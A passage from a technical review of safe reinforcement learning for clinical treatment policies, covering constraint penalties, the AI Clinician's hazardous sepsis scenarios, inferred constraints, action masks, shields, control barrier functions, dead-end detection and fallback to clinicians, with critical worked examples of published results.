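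In the records, doctors broke the rules in 7.9% of decisions, so the limit was looser than their own practice. A policy trained without the constraint broke them in 18.2% of decisions, and one trained with it in 7.8%. A more detailed description of the patient that accounted for missing measurements lowered these rates to 13.1% and 5.3%. Some breaches therefore seem to occur because the policy lacks information about the patient, and a better cost function would not correct those.

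### Four hazardous scenarios for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes this process through to the retraining of the AI Clinician. The team followed a safety-engineering method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), alternating between defining safety requirements and testing the model against them. They relied on published research and on expert clinicians, who refined the scenarios over several rounds, because there were no agreed doses for sepsis and no simulator good enough to explore the limits of safety.

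The four scenarios cover giving too little or too much of each drug. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. MAP in the table is mean arterial pressure.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
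| A | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 mmHg or less and CVP of 5 mmHg or less | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP of at least 75 mmHg, CVP of at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

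Clinicians made an unsafe decision at 21,489 (2.2%) of the 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III records. The four counts in the table add up to 1,000 more than this total, presumably because some decisions fit two scenarios. The original AI Clinician made unsafe recommendations at 20,079 decision points. It did better than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. The test treats every decision as independent, but each patient supplies many decisions, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are.

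Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision in the training records and retrained the model. They found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was needed to change the policy. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, this made one unsafe decision as bad as a 15-percentage-point rise in the patient's chance of dying, since 30 is 15% of the 200 points between the two outcomes. No clinical evidence supports that equivalence, and a fixed penalty, unlike a constraint, does not limit how many unsafe decisions the policy can make.

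The retrained model made unsafe recommendations at 18,929 decision points (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original model, trained without a penalty, already made 1,410 fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, which accounts for more than half of the reduction. Retraining with the penalty removed another 1,150, about 6% of the original model's total.

The AI Clinician recommends one treatment per state, which may explain part of the remainder. If a state includes some patients with a blood pressure of 50 and others with a blood pressure of 60, no penalty can make the policy treat only those below 55. Retraining did shift the policy towards low doses of vasopressor, possibly because the penalties for scenarios A and C discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

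### Why values of 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, that of the retrained policy at 90 and that of the clinicians at 0. They concluded that the constraints had improved safety without substantially impairing the policy, and that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance was "not really apparent". The figures are not enough to establish this, because the original policy's reward is based only on survival, while the retrained policy's also subtracts 30 points for each unsafe decision.

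An average of about one unsafe decision for every three patients would account for the whole 9.5-point gap (9.5 / 30 = 0.32), even if both policies saved the same number of lives. A fall of nearly five percentage points in survival would also produce that gap, if the scale still ran from −100 to +100. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties lower the estimate. To separate the two explanations, they would have to score both policies on survival alone and count unsafe decisions separately, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

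The figures are also implausible as survival rates. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die, and 0 would mean that half do. In Choudhary and colleagues' simulator, 22% die under the doctors' dosing.

### Contested thresholds, missing context and poor proxies

Doctors acted unsafely, by scenario A's definition, more than half the time when a patient's mean arterial pressure was below 55. Either doctors often neglect dangerously low pressure, or the definition counts many justified decisions as unsafe.

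Festor and colleagues trained models to predict from patient data when clinicians would make a decision that counted as unsafe. In scenario A, these decisions were more common among patients with less organ failure and low lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs receive too little oxygen. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, which suggests that the definition of unsafe is too broad. In scenario D, doctors were more likely to give large volumes of fluid to patients who were producing little urine. This is common practice, but Festor and colleagues point out that it can be harmful and may not help the kidneys, which suggests that the policy should not copy it.

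Some reasons for treatment decisions do not appear in the data. After certain brain haemorrhages, the arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. Scenario B would count this as an overdose. Dying patients can distort scenario A because their doctors may have deliberately stopped treating low pressure. The team tried to exclude these patients but expected that some remained. Those patients inflate the clinicians' count, and the model can also learn from them that low pressure needs no treatment.

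The thresholds are open to dispute. Scenario A uses 55 mmHg, ten points below the usual treatment target, and Festor and colleagues say that no clear threshold defines low blood pressure. A threshold of 65 would include more patients in danger, but it would also label more ordinary decisions as unsafe. The team therefore repeated its comparison of the original model with the clinicians at a range of blood-pressure thresholds. In scenarios A, B and D, the model made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians at every threshold tested, so that result does not depend on the exact cutoff. A similar check would be useful for the choice of penalty.

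A poor proxy is harder to correct than a badly chosen threshold, because moving the threshold does not make the measurement more informative. Scenarios C and D concern the volume of fluid in the patient's circulation, which doctors can't easily measure. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure (CVP) a poor proxy for this volume, but the closest one in the data. CVP can also rise when the heart pumps weakly or a ventilator raises the pressure in the chest, so a patient with a high reading may still need fluid. A policy that never broke a hard limit on CVP could therefore still give the wrong amount of fluid.

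The four scenarios also omit hazards that are difficult to define, such as giving a large, rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure. Festor and colleagues say a fully developed system should cover such cases, and their method lets designers add scenarios one at a time.

### Inferring limits from doctors' decisions

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses records of expert decisions to identify the constraints the experts seem to follow. It assumes that the designer knows the reward and that the experts pursue it within those constraints. If doctors consistently avoid a treatment that would earn more reward, the method infers that a constraint forbids it.

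*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a study from control engineering, describes the procedure as two alternating steps. One step trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint. The other step looks for the cost function $\hat c$ that best separates the policy's behaviour from that of the experts, $\pi_E$:

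$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \; \big[ J(\hat\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c) \big]$$

$J(\pi, c)$ is the cost of policy $\pi$ under cost function $c$. For example, suppose a policy trained only for survival gives a high vasopressor dose to patients with normal blood pressure in 30% of its decisions, while doctors do so in 1% of theirs. If each such decision has a cost of 1, the policy's cost is 0.29 higher per decision than the doctors'. If the policy and the doctors both withhold fluids in 10% of decisions, a cost function that penalizes withholding fluids gives them equal costs. The computer therefore selects the first cost function, retrains the policy under it and compares again. It stops when no available cost function gives the policy a higher cost than the doctors.

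Most early versions of the method needed a live environment for the policy to practise in. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang et al., 2024) adapted it to recorded treatments. The paper's cost function is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It takes in the patient's earlier observations and treatments as well as the current ones, so it can assign a cost to a sudden change between two doses that would each be acceptable alone. Because doctors' records contain few examples of reckless treatment, a second model generates simulated ones for comparison.

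Fang and colleagues report that the inferred constraint led to policies with lower estimated mortality and fewer unsafe decisions, such as excessive doses and abrupt changes. These results come from records and simulation, without new patients. They also do not show that this is the best offline method. Fang and colleagues reported no comparable offline work to test against, but *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presented another offline method the same year.

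Fang and colleagues also trained a sepsis policy with a hand-written cost function that used fixed cut-offs. The highest vasopressor dose the policy recommended was 0.0011 µg/kg/min, too little to have a useful effect. The smallest nonzero dose in the policy that Jia and colleagues tested is 0.04 µg/kg/min, about 36 times as much.

One line of the paper's appendix gives the hand-written vasopressor limit as 1 g when it should be 1 µg, so the units need checking. A similar misprint probably does not explain the figure of 0.0011, because 0.0011 mg would be 1.1 µg, which is above the limit and a very high dose.

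A limit of 1 µg/kg/min excludes only doses that doctors rarely use, so it cannot by itself explain a maximum dose about 900 times lower. Other parts of the cost, or the cost's weight in training, must have contributed. The result is evidence against this cost function, but it does not show that hand-written costs fail in general. The guideline-based cost in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* was also hand-written, and it reduced breaches to the doctors' level or lower with only a small fall in the policy's estimated value.

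With the inferred cost, the highest vasopressor dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min. This is 100 times higher and within the range that doctors use, but it is still low for the sickest patients. In the AI Clinician's data, a quarter of all vasopressor doses were roughly 0.45 or higher. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 would deny the sickest patients a treatment that doctors often consider necessary, so the inferred cost did not accurately reproduce the doctors' limits.

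### Do inferred limits copy doctors' mistakes?

A method that uses doctors' behaviour as the standard of safety can't detect a mistake that most of them make. In scenario D, doctors gave large volumes of fluid in 37% of cases in which the patient already appeared to have too much. A policy that did the same would be rated no less safe than the doctors, so the method wouldn't forbid it.

The method can even penalise better care. In scenario A, doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of cases of very low blood pressure. If a policy learned to treat every such patient, its clearest difference from the doctors would be that it treats low pressure more often, and the method could penalise it for doing so.

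Doctors' habits still contain useful information. Doctors follow many rules that no guideline states, and their individual errors tend to cancel out over thousands of decisions, though errors they share through training or hospital routine do not. The designer could use only survivors' records, but a patient can survive despite a bad decision. Another approach, which can tolerate imperfect data, learns from comparisons between courses of treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies this approach to clinical notes.

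Doctors may also avoid a treatment because it does not work, and their decisions alone may not show whether the reason was safety or lack of benefit. The method relies on the reward to distinguish the two reasons. If the reward overestimates the benefit of a high dose, doctors will appear to give up that benefit to stay within a safety limit, and the method will infer a limit that does not exist.

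Inferring the reward from the same decisions is difficult. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) showed that when experts act under safety constraints, their decisions can leave more uncertainty about the reward than they would without the constraints. Yet the reward must be known almost exactly, up to a constant, to remain valid when the constraints or the patients' responses change.

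Inferred limits can also become significantly less reliable when the place of use differs from the training environment, as *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* found. A limit inferred at one hospital may partly reflect its patients, staffing or equipment, so another hospital would need to test it again.

Hand-written rules are easier to correct than learned ones. A doctor can read a rule against "no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour when the pressure is below 55" and point out that it should not apply to a dying patient. A neural network that calculates a cost from a patient's whole history is much harder to review. It would be safer to show doctors the decisions that the network gives the highest costs and let them choose which ones should become rules. Known contraindications and maximum doses are already written down, so the network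 does not need to infer them.

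## How is a limit enforced at every decision?

Training under an average constraint makes dangerous recommendations rarer, but any single recommendation can still break the limit. To enforce a limit at every decision, the designer needs a check that runs on every recommendation. The simplest checks compare the proposed dose with a fixed number. More elaborate ones predict how the patient will respond, so they can fail when the prediction is wrong.

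### Clipping a dose

Clipping replaces any dose above the maximum with the maximum, and any dose below the minimum with the minimum:

$$a' = \min(\max(a,\; a_{\min}),\; a_{\max})$$

Here $a$ is the dose the policy proposes and $a'$ is the dose that reaches the doctor or the pump. The limits can depend on the previous dose. For example, a ketamine infusion might be limited to 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) and to changes of at most 5 per step. If it is now running at 4, the upper limit for the next step is 9, so a proposed dose of 15 is reduced to 9.

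Clipping doesn't require a model of how the patient responds, but it does require the correct weight and units. If a nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 154, a rate of 100 µg/kg/min passes the check, but the patient receives 220 µg/kg/min.

Clipping can also hide an error. A proposed dose of nine times the maximum suggests a serious error in a measurement or the policy, but clipping turns it into the highest dose allowed. Clipping small excesses and rejecting large ones with an alert would be safer.

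### Masking forbidden treatments

When the policy chooses from a list of treatments, an action mask removes the forbidden ones first. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if treatment $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it is forbidden. If a policy gives three antibiotics probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the patient is allergic to the first, the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. For a contraindication, the mask needs an accurate record but no prediction.

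A large penalty may look equivalent to a mask, but any finite penalty leaves some chance of the forbidden treatment. Most policy networks give each treatment a score, called a logit, and convert the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose two treatments have equal logits and the designer lowers one logit by 5. That treatment's probability falls from 50% to $e^{-5}/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.67%. A policy that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so it selects the discouraged treatment about twice a day. Lowering the logit by 10 instead reduces this to about once in 76 days for one patient, or once every four days on a ward of 20. A mask sets the logit to minus infinity, which makes the probability exactly zero.

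The penalty's effect also depends on how far the forbidden treatment's logit starts above those of the allowed treatments. If it starts 5 points above an allowed treatment's logit, subtracting 5 makes the two treatments equally likely. If it starts 6 points above every allowed treatment's logit, even a policy that always chooses the highest logit will choose the forbidden treatment after the same penalty.

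Penalties in the reward can also make training harder. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared them with masks in game environments, where many moves are invalid at any moment. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid moves grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Policies trained with a mask still behaved usefully after it was removed, but a medical policy must meet the much stricter standard of never choosing a forbidden action, so it would have to keep its mask in use.

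### Why the mask must also apply during learning

A mask added only after training can leave the policy planning around treatments that it will never be able to give. Many methods learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of each treatment in each state by looking one step ahead. With a mask, the target for each update is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a')$$

where $A(s')$ contains only the treatments allowed in the next state $s'$. Without a mask, the maximum covers every treatment.

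For example, suppose one treatment leads to state X and another to state Y. State X is worth 10 with a forbidden dose but only 2 with the best allowed one. State Y is worth 5 with an allowed dose. Learning without the mask gives X a value of 10, so the policy chooses the treatment that leads to X. The mask then removes the forbidden dose, which leaves a value of 2. Learning with the mask gives X a value of 2, so the policy chooses the treatment that leads to Y. Both policies obey the limit at every decision, but the one learned without the mask gives the patient worse care.

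### A mask for diabetes drugs

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, applied a mask after training to policies for type 2 diabetes. They used records of 1,302,461 visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore. At each visit the policy chooses one of 13 options: keep the present doses, raise them, lower them, or start a drug from one of ten groups. The rule picks the allowed option with the highest learned value:

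$$\pi_c(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Four contraindications define the allowed set. The policy may not start a drug from metformin's group when the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is below 30, or an SGLT2 inhibitor when it is below 45. It also may not start a GLP-1 drug in a patient with pancreatitis, or a sulphonylurea in a patient over 70.

Without the mask, a policy trained with a standard method, the double deep Q-network, followed each rule in 88% to 94% of the visits where the rule applied. A policy trained with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records, followed the rules in 98.7% to 99.7% of those visits, and doctors followed them in 98.1% to 100%. The mask raises both policies' figures to 100% by construction.

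Nambiar and colleagues report that the mask barely reduced the estimated value of the conservative policies. The estimate fell for three of the eight versions and rose for the other five. The largest fall, from 5.7 to 4.7, could be due to chance, because the masked estimate had a standard deviation of 1.7 across three training runs. The standard policy's estimate rose from −3.1 to −0.2.

They also prove a limit on how much the mask can reduce the policy's value, but it is too loose to be reassuring. Rewards in the study range from −6 to 1 per visit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance that the unmasked policy would ever break a rule, the limit is at least 7 points, which is more than the 6.7-point difference between the two training methods' estimates.

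A more practical gap is that the mask prevents the policy from starting a contraindicated drug but still lets it keep or raise the current dose. If a patient already takes metformin and their eGFR falls below 30, the policy can recommend a higher dose and still score 100%. To enforce the contraindication, the mask would also have to check the current prescription and force the drug to be stopped. The high scores before masking are also less impressive than they look, because a policy that always recommended no change would never break any of the four rules.

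Nambiar and colleagues also trained sepsis policies but did not apply the rule to them, so their results do not show how well a mask works for sepsis.

### Projecting onto the nearest allowed dose

Clipping handles one drug at a time. When a limit covers several drugs together, the filter can instead choose the allowed combination closest to the proposal:

$$a' = \arg\min_{\hat a}\; \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1$$

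Suppose two sedatives strengthen each other's effect, so a hospital requires their doses, each measured as a fraction of that drug's maximum, to sum to at most 1. The policy proposes 0.8 and 0.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.4. Projection replaces these with the closest permitted doses. With ordinary distance, it subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.6 and 0.4. If the designer counts a change in the second drug as twice as large, it gives 0.48 and 0.52. The choice of distance is therefore a medical decision, because it affects how much of each drug the patient receives.

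Projection needs no patient model when the limit is on the dose itself, but it needs one if $\varphi$ also depends on how the dose will affect blood pressure. It also needs a meaningful distance between actions, which a list of different drugs may not have. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this problem is common when actions are discrete. For example, if distance is measured by chemical similarity, the nearest alternative to penicillin is another penicillin, which is dangerous for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

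The nearest allowed dose may also be far from the best one. A policy might propose a high dose of one drug because it gives none of another. If a limit forces the first dose down, adding the second drug may be best, but projection leaves the second drug at zero.

### Were zero violations guaranteed or observed?

In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for dosing propofol and ketamine, two anaesthetics, on 614 episodes in burn patients aged 65 or over. They report that it broke its hard safety limits in 0.0% of cases, compared with 4.2% for what they call unconstrained reinforcement learning.

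The software recommended no doses above the ceilings because a final projection step caps propofol at 100 µg/kg/min and ketamine at 20. Only a fault in the code could let a higher dose through. This is a sound way to enforce a ceiling, but the result isn't evidence that the policy learned to dose safely, because the recommendations would also have stayed within the ceilings if the policy had proposed doses at random.

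The "unconstrained" version of the policy broke the ceilings 4.2% of the time. It had the same conservative training and lacked only the projection, so the comparison shows that the projection eliminated the violations. Yuan and colleagues instead credit conservative training with effectively eliminating them. The policy can request only 0 to 20 µg/kg/min of ketamine, so if both versions had that range, all the breaches must have involved propofol.

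The ceilings cover only part of what could harm a patient. The paper also counts "unsafe actions", which it does not define. These made up 2.1% of the constrained policy's decisions, compared with 8.1% without projection and 6.8% for a policy that imitated doctors. Even the 2.1% conflicts with the abstract's statement that the improvements came "without safety violations". Mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for 14.2% of the time with projection and 13.8% without it, so the ceilings did not reduce low blood pressure. All these outcomes come from a learned simulation of the patients, so the blood-pressure figures might not hold for real patients, although the guarantee on the dose would.

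### Looking ahead with a shield

A dose can be below every ceiling and still lower a particular patient's blood pressure too far. A look-ahead shield predicts the result of each proposed treatment and allows it only if the patient stays safe. If $R(s,a)$ is the set of all states the patient could reach next, the shield's test is

$$\varphi(s,a) = 1 \;\text{ if every } s' \in R(s,a) \text{ is safe and has some } a' \text{ with } \varphi(s',a')=1$$

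The first half of the test concerns the patient's next state. The second half requires a safe treatment to be available in that state and at each later decision in the period the shield covers. If the proposed treatment fails the test, the shield replaces it.

The set $R(s,a)$ has to cover every plausible patient response, including unusual ones. Suppose raising a sedative by 10 units lowers mean arterial pressure by 4 mmHg on average, but by anything from 2 to 6 mmHg in individual patients. The pressure is now 75 mmHg and must not fall below 65. A shield based on the average would allow an increase of 25 units, which would lower the most sensitive patient's pressure to 60. A shield based on the worst case would allow about 17 units. If the last increase has yet to take full effect and could lower the pressure by another 4 mmHg, only 6 mmHg of margin remains, and the largest safe increase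 is 10 units.

Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it covers everything relevant that the real system can do, and say that no method can prove safety without one. They also assume that the filter can observe the full state to within a known error. Patients rarely fit either assumption, because responses to the same drug differ widely and doctors can't directly measure the fluid in the circulation. Of the 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning in their review, most concern drones, cars, robots, power systems and games, and none is medical. Researchers have since built shields that predict blood glucose to keep insulin dosing safe.

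*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "no second dose within six hours of the first". The shield depends on the rules, a simplified model of the environment, and the policy's inputs and outputs, but not on the policy's internal workings. A hospital could therefore check the shield without understanding the neural network, and keep the same shield when the network changes. In the experiments, shielded policies did at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback was that the method needed an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

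In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe a shield that needs only a range for each transition probability, not an exact figure. The shield requires the policy to keep the rule with a stated probability even in the worst case within those ranges. Suppose 2 of 100 similar patients collapsed after a treatment, and the limit is 5%. The estimate of 2% passes, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so a shield that used this range would reject the treatment. With 20 collapses in 1,000 patients, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the treatment passes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

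### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the patient may approach a boundary. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it, and requires that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. (Some works, including Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, make $h$ negative in safe states, which reverses the inequality.)

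For a pressure floor of 65 mmHg, $h$ can be the pressure $m$ minus 65. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute, the pressure may fall by up to 1 mmHg a minute at 75 mmHg and by up to 0.2 at 67. It may not fall at 65, and below 65 it has to rise.

To turn this into a dose limit, the filter needs equations for how the state changes with and without the drug. Suppose the pressure would rise by 1 mmHg a minute without propofol, and each µg/kg/min of propofol $u$ reduces that by 0.025. The condition becomes

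$$1 - 0.025\,u \ge -0.1\,(m - 65)$$

The highest allowed rate is 80 at a pressure of 75, 48 at 67, 40 at 65 and 20 at 60. If the policy proposes a rate outside the allowed range, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed rate. The limit tightens gradually as the pressure falls, whereas a simple rule to stop the drug at 65 would act only once the patient reached that pressure, when earlier doses might still be taking effect.

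When the equations are only approximate, Krasowski and colleagues add a bounded error term and require the condition to hold for the worst error. A suitable $h$ can also be difficult to find. Blood pressure alone may not be enough if part of the last dose has yet to act, because two patients can both be at 67 while one's pressure is rising and the other's is falling.

### Turning a lifetime limit into a limit on each dose

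A filter that checks each dose separately can't enforce a limit on the total. For doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can harm the heart, oncologists usually cap the lifetime total at around 450 to 550 mg per square metre of body surface. If the limit is 450 and each cycle adds 60, the eighth cycle exceeds the limit.

As in the earlier two-action example, the policy needs the remaining allowance as part of its state. Sootla and colleagues start the allowance $z$ at the total limit $d$ and update it after each decision:

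$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

The cost $c_t$ is the dose, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. For a lifetime dose, $\gamma_c$ has to be 1, which makes the update a simple subtraction. They used this value in all their experiments. If each cycle counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, a limit of 450 would permit 13 cycles and a true total of 780.

After seven cycles the allowance is 30, so a mask that removes every dose larger than $z$ blocks the eighth full cycle. The mask is exact because the dose is known before the patient receives it. It requires the patient's full dose history but no model of the heart. Someone who received 240 at another hospital should start with an allowance of 210, enough for three more full cycles. If that record is missing, the mask would allow seven more, for a total of 660.

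Sootla and colleagues penalised exceeding the allowance instead of using a mask, because the costs in their tasks depended on where a simulated machine ended up. In the double pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of runs that went over the limit. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 made such runs slightly more common, which they attribute to numerical problems in training. A higher penalty therefore does not reliably bring a policy closer to obeying a hard limit.

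Including the allowance in the state also helps the policy plan. In the double pendulum task, a policy trained with the penalty but without the allowance in its state left much of the allowance unused and performed worse, because it had no information about how much remained. One policy can also serve patients with different histories. Policies trained on a limit of 60 performed about as well on limits of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits. Some runs exceeded the limit, but training with random limits between 5 and 100 made this less common.

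### When no treatment is allowed

Every filter described so far works only if at least one treatment passes. The diabetes rules guarantee this because they remove at most four of 13 options. Other sets of limits can conflict, leaving no treatment that satisfies them all.

In the burns study, propofol has a ceiling of 100 µg/kg/min, and its rate can change by at most 20 µg/kg/min in five minutes. If a doctor sets the rate to 130 by hand and then asks the computer for advice, the limit on changes allows 110 to 150 and the ceiling allows 0 to 100, so no rate satisfies both. A designer who notices this conflict could avoid it by letting the rate fall faster whenever it is above the ceiling.

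When the allowed set is empty, a masked policy can pick a forbidden treatment at random. Many programs implement a mask by replacing forbidden logits with a very large negative number, because infinity causes arithmetic errors. If every treatment is forbidden, every logit becomes the same number, and the formula gives all treatments equal probability. The program has to check for an empty set before it applies the mask.

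Barrier functions have the same problem. If the patient's pressure is 67 mmHg and would fall by 0.5 mmHg a minute even without propofol, stopping the drug can't satisfy the condition, which allows a fall of only 0.2 mmHg a minute. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility as an open problem for hard barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the system safe but prevents it from reaching its goal. A sedation filter in deadlock could keep the dose too low for the patient to become unconscious enough for surgery.

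### Treatments that leave no safe option later

A treatment can be within its limits now but leave no safe option afterwards. For example, a doctor may give a normal dose of a drug that paralyses the muscles before inserting a breathing tube. If the tube can't be placed, the patient can no longer breathe unaided. A mask that checks only the current dose would allow the drug, while a look-ahead shield would block it for a patient whose airway is known to be difficult, provided the shield's model included failed insertions.

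Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched hospital records for such situations. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever the treatment. They train a network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, without discounting. With perfect estimates, the best achievable value $Q_D(s,a)$ is then minus the lowest possible probability of death after treatment $a$. Their safety rule caps how often the policy may choose it:

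$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability 0.8, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This limit is weaker than a mask, because a policy that chose the treatment 20% of the time at each of six decisions in a day would have a 74% chance of choosing it at least once.

The rule can also be impossible to satisfy for the sickest patients. If only two treatments exist and each carries a 60% risk of death, the policy can choose each with a probability of at most 40%. Those probabilities add up to at most 80%, but any policy's must add up to 100%. In a true dead-end, where death is certain under every treatment, every cap is zero, although the doctor still has to do something, if only to relieve pain.

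Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. A second network estimated the chance of recovery, and the system raised a red flag when both networks' estimates passed set thresholds. Twenty-four hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it identified 2.7% of those who died as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

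The low false-positive rates still allow many false alarms relative to correct ones, because survivors greatly outnumber deaths. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole group, the system flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. Those five flags were errors, because by definition nobody survives a dead-end. The red threshold also corresponds to an estimated 25% risk of death, which is far from certain.

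Some flags may reflect doctors' decisions to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record before an expected death as the death, including cases where staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop. A network trained on these records could learn to rate a state as hopeless because doctors had stopped treating patients in it. The researchers had not tested the method at another hospital. They intend the flags as warnings to doctors and say that nobody should use the method alone to deny treatment.

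### Fallback rules and handover

Krasowski and colleagues describe two common replacements for a single rejected action: a random choice from the safe set and a fixed fail-safe controller. On their pendulum and drone tasks, replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than projection or masking. However, no hospital would accept a random dose, and neither replacement helps if no safe treatment exists, so a designer has to decide in advance what happens when the filter rejects every treatment.

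| Fallback | Where it can work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Give no drug | Optional treatment, such as an extra painkiller | Stopping a vasopressor suddenly can make blood pressure collapse |
| Keep the last dose | A short gap in a stable patient | The last dose may be causing the problem |
| Continue the last plan the shield approved | A look-ahead shield with a reliable model | The plan relies on predictions that may have just failed |
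| Relax limits in a fixed order | Conflicts between known limits | The order may not suit this patient |
| Hand over to a clinician | Missing data or an unusual patient | Nobody may be free to respond in time |

No single fallback suits every drug. Stopping is usually the safe state for a machine, but some patients need insulin or vasopressors to stay alive. Relaxing limits in a fixed order at least makes the priorities explicit, so doctors can review them before anyone uses the system. If the pressure is 60 and the vasopressor is already at its maximum, they might decide to tolerate the low pressure for ten minutes while someone looks for a cause.

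Handing the decision to a clinician is the best choice when the computer lacks information that a doctor at the bedside can get. Yuan and colleagues' system calculates a confidence score from the width of its predictions, how recent the measurements are, and how much several value estimates disagree. If the score is below 2.5 out of 5, the system withholds its recommendation and shows the clinician which data are missing, such as a blood test not done in the past 12 hours. This happened at 7.3% of decisions. With a decision every five minutes, that would be about 21 handovers per patient per day, which an anaesthetist in the operating room could manage but a nurse responsible for several patients might not.

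When a policy hands over a decision, the pump still has to run at some rate until someone responds. Handover therefore needs a fallback, with a time limit and a second person to call. Handovers also make a policy harder to evaluate, because they remove the decisions where its uncertainty is highest. A fair test would include whatever the patient received during handovers.

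## How can clinical guidelines be encoded as preferences?

A filter suits a rule without exceptions, such as a maximum dose. Most guideline recommendations have exceptions, and their wording roughly indicates how many. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the current international guideline for adults with sepsis, uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations, which apply to almost every patient they describe. It uses "we suggest" for conditional ones, which are the better choice for most such patients, but doctors may depart from them because of a patient's condition or wishes.

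The guideline panel also rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the advice. *Hot off the presses* (Windsor, 2026), a short summary of the new edition, notes that "very low" certainty may simply mean that no reliable study exists.

The initial target for mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg. Because clinicians can't hold a patient at exactly 65, the 2026 edition accepts a range, for example within 5 mmHg of the target. For patients aged 65 or over, it suggests a target of 60 to 65 mmHg, a conditional recommendation with low-certainty evidence. CHEST Physician lists this lower target among the main changes from the 2021 edition.

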